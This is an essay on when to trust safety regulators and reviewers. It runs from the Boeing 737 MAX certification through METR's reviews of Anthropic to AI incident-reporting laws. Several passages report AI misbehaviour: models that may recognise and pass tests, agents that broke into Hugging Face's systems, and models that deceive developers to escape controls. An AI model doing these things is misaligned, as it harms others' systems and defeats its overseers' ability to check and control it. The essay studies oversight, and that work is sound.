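Boeing designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after test flights. The safety assessment it gave the FAA still contained the lower figure, as Gates (2019) reported in *Flawed analysis, failed oversight*. In 2016, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about when MCAS could activate.

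Boeing also withheld a warning that came from its own tests. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Safety assessments assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, which Good Morning America reports diverted attention from it during certification.

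The FAA had certified the MAX based on an outdated description of MCAS and an assumption that one of Boeing's own tests had contradicted. Concealment does not explain everything, because the committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed, but the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. Passengers could see that the FAA still considered the MAX safe to fly, but they had no access to that estimate.

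Other countries had traditionally accepted the FAA's certificates with limited checks. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and European regulators later reviewed the plane themselves before letting it fly again. Expert regulators seem to have trusted the certificate too much, so passengers could hardly have been expected to doubt it.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

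AI developers have no equivalent of an aircraft certificate, so much of the public evidence comes from their own reports and from outside reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It also listed reasons for doubt, including that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed.

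METR's reviewers thought the low risk rating was probably right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training them to behave well (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

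In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) sums up the review with the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is accurate, but it leaves out why METR thought the risk was low, which determines how long the reassurance lasts. Safeguards strong enough to contain one model may also contain its successor, but if a model is safe because it can't do much damage, that reason weakens with every more capable model.

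Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report could therefore have reasoned well and still been too confident. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with candour on the assumption that it did not leave out the worst, which readers with only the public version cannot check.

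The reviewers' information was limited too, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could notice omissions from the public version but not from the internal one. Anthropic could also have blocked or redacted their review, although it did neither.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions are justified.

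Two METR publications in November show what greater access can add. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But after seeing extensive private data, the reviewers thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers still have to trust METR for much of the conclusion, though they know how much they cannot check.

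In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR's role as a check on Anthropic could mislead people about how much oversight exists. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

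METR's record counts against the idea that it simply approves whatever Anthropic writes. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a critical finding but cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model, whereas the FAA can ground an aircraft. People who hear that independent experts are working inside the company may not realise that those experts cannot block a release.

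### When it makes sense to trust the overseer

Despite these failures, people still have reason to pay attention to certificates and regulators. Trusting competent oversight lets them benefit from machines they could never check themselves, and someone who refused to trust any inspector would have to give up most modern technology.

Aviation supports this argument despite the MAX crashes. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated in *Airline safety* that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both crashes. The figure for the previous decade was one in 7.9 million. Regulation is only one reason flying is so safe, but passengers who boarded without thinking about safety were relying on a system with an excellent record.

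Direct evidence also shows that inspections can protect people. California's workplace safety agency chose some firms for inspection at random, which let Levine, Toffel and Johnson compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), they report that inspected workplaces had a 9.4% drop in injuries and a 26% drop in the cost of injuries. They found no sign that the inspections led to job losses.

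People do not always let official approval override other evidence. In a 2020 survey experiment, Kreps and colleagues asked 1,971 American adults about hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. People were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose a vaccine with full FDA approval than one with only emergency authorisation. Increasing a vaccine's effectiveness from 50% to 90% raised that likelihood by 16 points.

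People have less reason to trust an overseer when nobody can check its record. Airline passengers can rely on the FAA partly because crashes are hard to hide and researchers can count them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether more capable AI systems would try to escape human control. Good results on a developer's tests may mean only that training has taught the models to pass them. She therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies in this area, since an auditor needs an accepted standard to check against. Even an honest reviewer with full access could be wrong for years without anyone noticing, because there is no count of failures to reveal the error.

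## Should regulators follow public fears or correct them?

Experts and the public can both misjudge a machine for years without anyone noticing. Scholars have long argued over which should decide how much to spend on safety. Stephen Breyer, who later joined the US Supreme Court, wanted experts insulated from politics to decide. Cass Sunstein wants regulators to use cost-benefit analysis to restrain both fear and neglect. Slovic and the law professor Dan Kahan reply that public fears express values, which experts have no special authority to correct.

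Regulators have a strong case for correcting the public when someone has measured how often a machine fails and people have the figure wrong. The case is weaker for rare catastrophes, because experts' estimates are uncertain and people can reasonably disagree about how much worse it is for many people to die in one disaster than in separate accidents.

### Two systems with the same expected harm

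An invented case makes the positions easier to compare. System A suggests drug doses in hospitals. Each year it makes thousands of small errors that nobody notices. Most do little harm, but together they kill 100 people, one at a time. System B controls chemical plants. It almost never kills anyone, but each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and killing 100,000 people, so it also kills an average of 100 people a year.

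A second program to check system A's doses would cost $300 million a year and prevent half the deaths, or $6 million per death prevented. An independent shutdown system for system B would cost $750 million a year and halve the chance of failure, or $15 million per death prevented. Regulators normally spend up to $10 million to prevent a death.

If regulators simply followed public alarm, they would order the safeguard for B and ignore A. The rating studies found that people want strict control of hazards that could kill many at once, as B could, whereas A's victims look like ordinary hospital deaths.

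### Breyer's case for insulated experts

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Breyer started from how unevenly American agencies spent money on safety. Zubler's (1994) review gives some of his examples. Each life saved cost about $100,000 under a rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins and $4.2 billion under a rule on hazardous waste. Cleaning up a waste dump in New Hampshire cost an extra $9.3 million so that children could safely eat the soil on more days of the year, although no child was likely to eat any. Another review notes that Breyer listed 21 rules costing more than $10 million per life saved.

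Breyer blamed a vicious circle in which the public overestimates a risk, Congress demands strong action, and agencies set extreme standards based on uncertain science. The standards look arbitrary, so the public becomes more suspicious and demands more. He doubted that better communication would help. Instead, he proposed a small central group of civil servants, with experience in several agencies, who would set priorities across the whole government.

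In the invented case, Breyer's experts would order the safeguard for A and refuse the one for B. If regulators could find enough other safeguards that prevent deaths as cheaply as A's, the $750 million that B's shutdown system would cost could prevent 125 deaths instead of 50. His approach would therefore also protect people from a hazard they had never complained about. Breyer's own example of a neglected hazard was radon.

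At Breyer's 1994 confirmation hearings, Senator Joe Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer had argued in the book that a single group with published criteria would give Congress and the public fewer, clearer decisions to judge. Zubler accepts much of this but objects that people differ in how much risk they will take, so one official answer can't suit everyone.

The figures are also disputed. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling argued in 1998 that many of the highest costs in such tables came from rules that agencies never adopted, or from giving little weight to deaths decades in the future. How much a future death should count is a moral question, so even a cost per life can contain a value judgement.

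### Sunstein and the precautionary principle

Sunstein agrees that the public often gets risks wrong, through the availability heuristic and probability neglect. He adds group polarization, in which like-minded people tend to become more extreme after talking to one another. But he also criticises the precautionary principle, a rule that many governments have adopted in response to uncertain dangers.

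The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers the weak ones sensible. Under these, regulators need not wait for proof of harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* quotes a stronger version from the 1982 United Nations World Charter for Nature, which says that when "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed."

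Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle is incoherent because every option carries risks. If system B prevents ordinary chemical accidents that used to kill 150 workers a year, switching it off would bring those deaths back, but leaving it on risks 100,000 deaths. A regulator who must avoid every possible serious harm can therefore neither allow B nor ban it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

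A defender of the principle could reply that whoever introduces the new machine should bear the burden of proof. That would settle the matter but treat the 150 familiar deaths as more acceptable than 100 expected deaths from something new. A better reply is to limit the principle to catastrophes. Sunstein proposes something similar, a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks. He combines it with close attention to costs and benefits, and with "libertarian paternalism", which steers people towards better choices without removing the alternatives. For A, that could mean switching the dose check on by default and letting hospitals turn it off.

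Sunstein would therefore order or encourage the safeguard for A. His answer for B depends on how much extra weight a catastrophe deserves. At $15 million per death prevented, the shutdown system fails the $10 million test. It would pass if each death in a disaster counted at least 1.5 times as much as a death on its own.

Kahan and his colleagues describe Sunstein as wanting to hand regulation to politically insulated experts. But Sunstein also argues for deliberative democracy, in which officials take public concerns seriously and have to give reasons for what they do. On this view, officials use cost-benefit figures to inform their decisions but aren't bound by them.

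### Slovic and Kahan on the values behind fear

In *Perception of risk*, Slovic concluded that the public lacks some of the experts' information but has a richer idea of risk, which includes legitimate concerns that experts usually leave out. People living near B's plants could accept the 1 in 1,000 figure and still object that the risk is unfair or that they never agreed to it.

Slovic's argument supports the safeguard for B, but it doesn't justify neglecting A. Patients who don't know that A makes errors haven't expressed a view about those errors. If they learned of the deaths, they might object to them too, since they never agreed to let a program choose their doses.

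Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues went further in criticizing Sunstein. Kahan (2005), in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, describes three accounts of how people judge risk. In the first, people weigh costs and benefits rationally. In the second, which he attributes to Sunstein and Breyer, people try to do this but make systematic errors. In the third, Kahan's own, people adopt whatever view of a risk best expresses their idea of a good society, a tendency he calls cultural cognition. For instance, egalitarians tend to want strict gun control because they dislike what guns stand for, and individualists oppose it for similar reasons.

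Kahan, Slovic and colleagues conclude in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that expert cost-benefit analysis corrects factual errors but also detaches the law from ordinary people's ideas of how society should be. Experts may know more about death rates, but they can't claim special knowledge of whether a society should be more equal or more individualistic. Kahan and colleagues also found that cultural values help explain why experts disagree with one another.

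Sunstein replied in 2006 that cultural cognition is mostly a form of error. In his view, people with little information copy the beliefs of those around them or let their politics affect their factual beliefs. He thinks a democracy should respond to people's values but not to their mistakes. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that anyone truly committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss popular views of risk as faulty reasoning.

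Systems A and B show where each side has a point. Someone who believes A never makes a mistake is wrong, whatever their politics. Cultural cognition also can't easily explain why almost everyone would ignore A, since people don't quarrel over a hazard nobody has noticed, so Sunstein's account fits A better. With B, an individualist and an egalitarian could accept the same odds and still disagree about whether a company may impose that risk on its neighbours, and more data would not settle their disagreement.

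It is less clear that careful reasoning makes cultural conflict worse. Cultural Cognition Project (2016) traces a later experiment, *Motivated Numeracy*, to this dispute. *Motivated Numeracy* found that people who were good with numbers divided more sharply along political lines than others when they interpreted data about gun control. If that result holds, it casts doubt on the idea that skilled analysts can set their values aside. But Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample.

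Kahan also has doubts about letting public fears decide. If people want a risk regulated mainly to show that another group's way of life is wrong, a liberal state has reason to refuse. He suggests that the dry language of cost-benefit analysis might keep cultural battles out of the law, but he is undecided.

| Position | Safeguard for A | Safeguard for B | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow public alarm | No | Yes | Which hazard people notice and dread |
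| Breyer | Yes | No | Cost per death prevented |
| Sunstein | Yes, perhaps as a default | Only if disaster deaths count at least 1.5 times as much | Costs and benefits, with extra caution about catastrophe |
| Slovic | Probably, once people know of the errors | Probably | Consent, fairness and catastrophe as well as deaths |
| Kahan | No fixed answer | No fixed answer | A procedure that respects conflicting values |
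| Strong precautionary principle | Stop A until people understand it | Stop B until people understand it | Whether anyone can rule out serious harm |

### When experts have no measured rate

Hospitals could measure A's death rate by comparing its doses with patients' records, but nobody could measure B's failure rate this way. If B ran for 20 years without a disaster, its yearly chance of failure could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a failure. Estimates of B's failure rate therefore have to come from models and expert judgement.

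Suppose some experts put B's yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 100 and others at 1 in 10,000. On the first estimate, the shutdown system would prevent an average of 500 deaths a year at $1.5 million each, which would be a bargain. On the second, it would prevent an average of five, at $150 million each. A regulator who takes a weighted average of the two estimates should order the system if the higher one gets more than about 14% of the weight. Cost-benefit analysis can identify that threshold, but it can't determine how much to trust each group.

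Breyer recognised that regulators often extrapolate from animal studies or short tests, which can make their decisions look subjective. Pollak (1995), in *Regulating Risks*, questioned whether quantitative risk assessment deserves its reputation as the scientific part of regulation. If it doesn't, someone who wants something made safer is disagreeing with one group of experts rather than with a measurement, and a regulator can't call that person irrational merely for siding with the more pessimistic experts.

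Uncertainty doesn't make every fear reasonable, though. A person who puts B's yearly chance of failure at one in two is far above the estimates of both groups of experts. Someone who would pay the same for the safeguard whether the chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 is neglecting probability, whichever estimate is right. Expert disagreement doesn't show that the public is right, nor does it support people who assume that B is safe because it has never failed.

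### Do informed citizens want something different?

Citizens' panels offer regulators a middle course between following raw public opinion and overruling it. Organisers select members of the public, usually partly by lottery, give them balanced information, let them question experts, and ask for their views after discussion. If these informed participants still want more safety than a cost-benefit test would justify, ignorance is less likely to be the reason.

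Panels chosen to reflect the population could still be prone to what Sunstein calls group polarization, in which like-minded people become more extreme after talking to each other. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) summarises research in which such panels overcame polarization and were hard for elites to manipulate. That is plausible, because these panels contain fewer like-minded people than a campaign group does.

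The largest test on AI with a comparison group took place in October 2023, when Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people in four countries for a weekend of online discussion about chatbots. Another 1,108 people answered the surveys without taking part. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report these results:

| Country | AI has a positive impact, before | AI has a positive impact, after | Proposals on which opinion moved differently from the comparison group |
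|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 7 |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 8 |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 11 |
| US | 49.8% | 54.4% | 4 |

Chance alone would produce about two such differences per country among the 36 proposals compared, so discussion seems to have changed some opinions but left most unchanged. The changes in the middle columns are weaker evidence because they aren't adjusted for any change in the comparison group. By the end, more participants had tried a chatbot, which may have improved their view of AI as much as the discussion did.

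In Spain and the United States, participants' agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points, even as their views of AI became more positive. Discussion most clearly changed views on consent. Compared with people who did not take part, participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, but more willing to allow it if users knew and could delete their history.

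Discussion can also increase support for AI in more serious decisions. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment on using AI to help place refugees, assign people to welfare-to-work programmes and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive overall as they learned about these uses. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in November 2025. They were cautious about medical and financial uses but open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get their approval before completing an action.

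Informed citizens still ask for oversight. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days and called for a federal AI office and limits on AI systems' power to make decisions alone. Discussion may not have created this demand, because 70% of the 734 people surveyed beforehand already wanted the authorities to regulate AI strictly.

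These panels are an imperfect guide to public opinion. Only about one in ten of the people YouGov first interviewed for the Meta forum took part, and people willing to give up a weekend may differ from those who aren't. Organisers also choose the questions, and Meta's participants discussed how chatbots should behave, not whether a regulator should be able to withdraw one from sale. Open consultations have a bigger selection problem. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists corporate accountability for harm among the three most popular themes, but any Californian could join the consultation, so people with strong views probably had more influence.

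Some scholars want citizens' assemblies to have a larger role. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent British assembly. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a global assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop.

A panel could decide whether deaths in a disaster from system B should count 1.5 times as much as other deaths, because that is a question of values. It could also hear about system A's errors, which most voters would never notice, but it could not discover whether B's chance of failure was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If it advised against the shutdown system, the politicians who took that advice would still have to answer to millions of people who had not heard the evidence.

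## How can disclosure and oversight be designed for these biases?

Regulators can settle in advance who must report failures, who counts them and what happens when the count gets too high, so that they don't have to decide after every scare whether to follow the public or overrule it. Aviation and nuclear power have used such rules for decades, and lawmakers have begun to copy some of them for AI. Researchers have tested only a few of these rules, so most of the case for applying them to AI rests on analogy.

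| Problem | Response | Precedent | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the failure | Compulsory incident reports, protected near-miss reports, random checks | Aviation's confidential reporting system | People report only what they notice | Analogy |
| One accident causes great alarm | Failure rates, and an investigator separate from the regulator | US transport accident investigations | Slow, and the advice is not binding | Tests of how to word rates; analogy for the investigator |
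| Attention fades | Funding from fees, and thresholds fixed in advance | US nuclear inspections | Thresholds miss faults nobody foresaw | Analogy |
| Signs of oversight reassure too much | Independent reviewers who say what they could not check | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Companies control access | A test of independence; none of stating limits |

### Failures that nobody notices

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

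The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, makes such warnings easier to share. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send accounts of mistakes and close calls to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes accounts in a searchable database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promises not to use a report against the person who filed it unless the report describes a crime or an accident. A pilot who reports an unintended violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. NASA has received more than two million reports.

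A similar system for AI could collect accounts from nurses who caught a wrong dose, or from engineers who stopped an agent before it deleted a shared file. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they can expose a defect before it hurts anyone. But a promise of leniency would probably not have persuaded Guidant to disclose its short circuits, because the company itself had reasons to stay silent. The law has to penalise makers that conceal failures and protect employees who report them.

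Flying became much safer after 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so nobody can say how many accidents the reporting system prevented. NASA also warns that the number of reports can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

Compulsory reporting doesn't help with failures that nobody notices. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had not reported 86% of the patient harm events in its sample, partly because they did not recognise them as reportable.

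Suppose 100 doctors each dictate 200 notes with software that gets one dose in 1,000 wrong. The 20,000 notes contain about 20 wrong doses. If the doctors notice one in ten and report half of those, the hospital hears about one error and might conclude that the software fails once in 20,000 notes. If the hospital instead compared 3,000 randomly chosen notes with the recordings, it would find three errors on average and have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The check would take 100 hours at two minutes a note. The hospital could also estimate the error rate, because it would know how many notes it had checked.

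Companies can reasonably object that compulsory reporting makes serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. Most of the driverless-car crashes in the IIHS study were so minor that an ordinary driver would not have reported them to the police. Regulators can reduce the burden by asking for a full account of each serious failure and only a monthly count of minor ones. The FDA did something similar for medical devices, but it kept millions of those reports where doctors could not see them. Publishing the counts would avoid that mistake with little extra work.

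### Alarm after a single accident

After an accident, people need to know how often the machine fails and whether other machines share the fault. A regulator could require every official accident notice to give the number of similar failures so far, the miles or uses over which they happened, and whether other machines run the same software. A low failure rate alone could falsely reassure people if the cause was an update the whole fleet installed last week.

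Every notice should use the same base, such as 10,000 uses, so that people can compare products. But participants in the experiments on risk figures judged numbers on a page, so the results can't show whether an exposure figure would calm people who have just watched a crash on the news.

People also have to believe whoever supplies the facts. An agency that approved a machine may be reluctant to admit that it missed a fault. Congress made the NTSB independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the agencies that write the rules. The NTSB can't fine anyone or order a recall, and US law keeps its findings about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages. It usually publishes the basic facts within about a month, so journalists have something reliable to report long before it names a cause.

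This separation has drawbacks. The NTSB published its report on the San Antonio crash about two years later, and a company can change its software many times in that period. Regulators may also ignore the recommendations. Investigators need records, too. Airliners carry flight recorders, but an AI company might delete the logs that would explain a failure. The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months.

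### Attention that fades

Voters seldom reward prevention, so politicians have little reason to spend money on safety in a year without accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers nearly all its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. Congress still approves the total, but the fees make the budget depend less on public worry about reactors. A regulator funded by an industry might become too friendly to that industry. The danger is smaller than it was with PIP's breast implants, because a nuclear plant cannot switch to a more lenient inspector.

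The NRC also sets rules in advance for when it will act, and they apply whether or not a reactor is in the news. One of its measures is the number of sudden unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, which is roughly a year. A reactor with three or fewer is rated green, one with more than three white, more than six yellow and more than 25 red. Worse ratings bring more inspections, and poor results on several measures can lead the NRC to close the plant.

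Near-miss data can accumulate for years if no threshold requires anyone to act on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners there had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times, or about once for every 11,000 airline take-offs and landings. The FAA restricted the helicopter route only after the collision.

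A threshold can also keep a regulator from overreacting to a machine's failures. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars is exactly as safe as the regulator requires and averages three serious crashes a year. If the regulator halted the fleet after any serious crash, it would do so in 95% of years even though nothing was wrong. If it waited for seven crashes, it would halt a safe fleet in about 3% of years. If a bad update tripled the crash rate, the fleet would reach seven crashes within a year 79% of the time. The regulator would also need the power to act sooner if two crashes had the same cause, because otherwise a bad update could cause seven serious crashes before the regulator stepped in.

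Thresholds work only for failures that someone thought to measure. The indicators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had been green before workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure.

A threshold can also go out of date. California's main law on advanced AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model might need fewer. The state's technology department must therefore recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. Putting the number in law gives the public more protection, because a company that sets its own threshold can move it when it becomes inconvenient.

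### Reassurance that goes too far

Long safety reports can make people trust a company more than they should. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive on the company's own reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An outside reviewer can correct for this by reading what the company left out, as METR did at Anthropic.

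The timing of the review matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have prevented the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, because it happened much earlier in development. They also miss risks that depend on how a company uses and monitors its models internally. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, but it has an interest in this proposal because it hopes to be one of those evaluators.

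More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks AI companies to use several evaluating organisations and give them full control over what they write. An AI company should not own its evaluator, do other significant business with it or tie its pay to the findings.

The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat supports going further than the letter does. False reports fell sharply once the factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. But the researchers also rechecked the auditors' work, so the result can't show which change mattered most. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder for AI than for pollution, because few organisations can evaluate AI systems.

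Reviewers also need to say what they could not check. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works about AI evaluation, offers a template that covers who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access they had, how they protected the process from interference and who reviewed their work. SecureBio, which assesses whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, already reports how long it had access to a model and how any shortage of time or resources probably affected its judgement.

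A useful verdict might read "We think the risk is low, but we could not examine how the company trained the model." It is unclear whether readers would take in the second half. Mowshowitz's heading about METR's review gave the verdict but not the reasons behind it. Readers who do notice such gaps could lose trust in careful reviews as well as poor ones.

A pilot at OpenAI will test some of these ideas. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

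Voluntary schemes let companies offer less than they promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and three other organisations, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

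Publishing details of a weakness can help attackers, so companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some information. Software researchers often tell the maker about a flaw privately, then publish it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. GovAI argues that working inside a company also lets evaluators see sensitive material under tighter security. California allows companies to black out parts of their safety documents for security reasons or to protect trade secrets. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why, so that readers at least know something is missing.

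### What the law requires in December 2026

The table compares the main rules on reporting AI and automated-driving failures in the European Union and the United States.

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom and how fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Developers: serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities, "without undue delay" | No routine publication of reports |
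| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Makers: serious incidents | National authorities, within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive cases | No routine publication of reports |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models: critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
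| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of the most advanced models: critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Yearly reports from that office |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order (since 2021, revised June 2025) | Named companies: certain crashes at Level 2 and above | NHTSA, within five days for serious crashes and monthly for lesser driverless ones | Individual reports, with some details withheld, and no mileage |

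The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices start in August 2028. Providers of general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", which a voluntary code of practice defines as within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label deepfakes. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Like other AI labels, these disclosures do little to help people catch silent errors.

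The two state laws deal with catastrophes. In California, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or the start of a disaster. One exception resembles a compulsory near-miss report. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has grown. A chatbot that gives thousands of voters the wrong deadline would not count. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face might not have counted either, because it is debatable whether the agents were deceiving their developer.

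NHTSA's order is the only one of the five that makes individual reports public, though companies can ask the agency to withhold their description of a crash. Confidential AI reports may contain details that would help an attacker, but secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding patterns the regulator missed, as it did with the FDA's hidden database. None of these rules requires companies to publish how much their products are used alongside their reports, so California's yearly summary could show that incidents had doubled without showing whether use of the models had tripled.

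Deadlines and penalties affect how much companies tell regulators. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted many crash reports months late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $300 million for the same company. If that company expected a disclosure to lose it tens of millions of dollars in sales, it would have a financial reason to break the California rule, but not the EU rule if it thought regulators were likely to find out.

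No federal law overrides the two state laws, although Congress has considered several proposals. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft that would override state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in July, would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

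Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Federal pre-emption would spare companies from filing different reports in each state. But if the federal law were weak, states could no longer fill its gaps, such as the lack of near-miss reporting.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

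On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law for the most advanced AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the overall pace of development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases.

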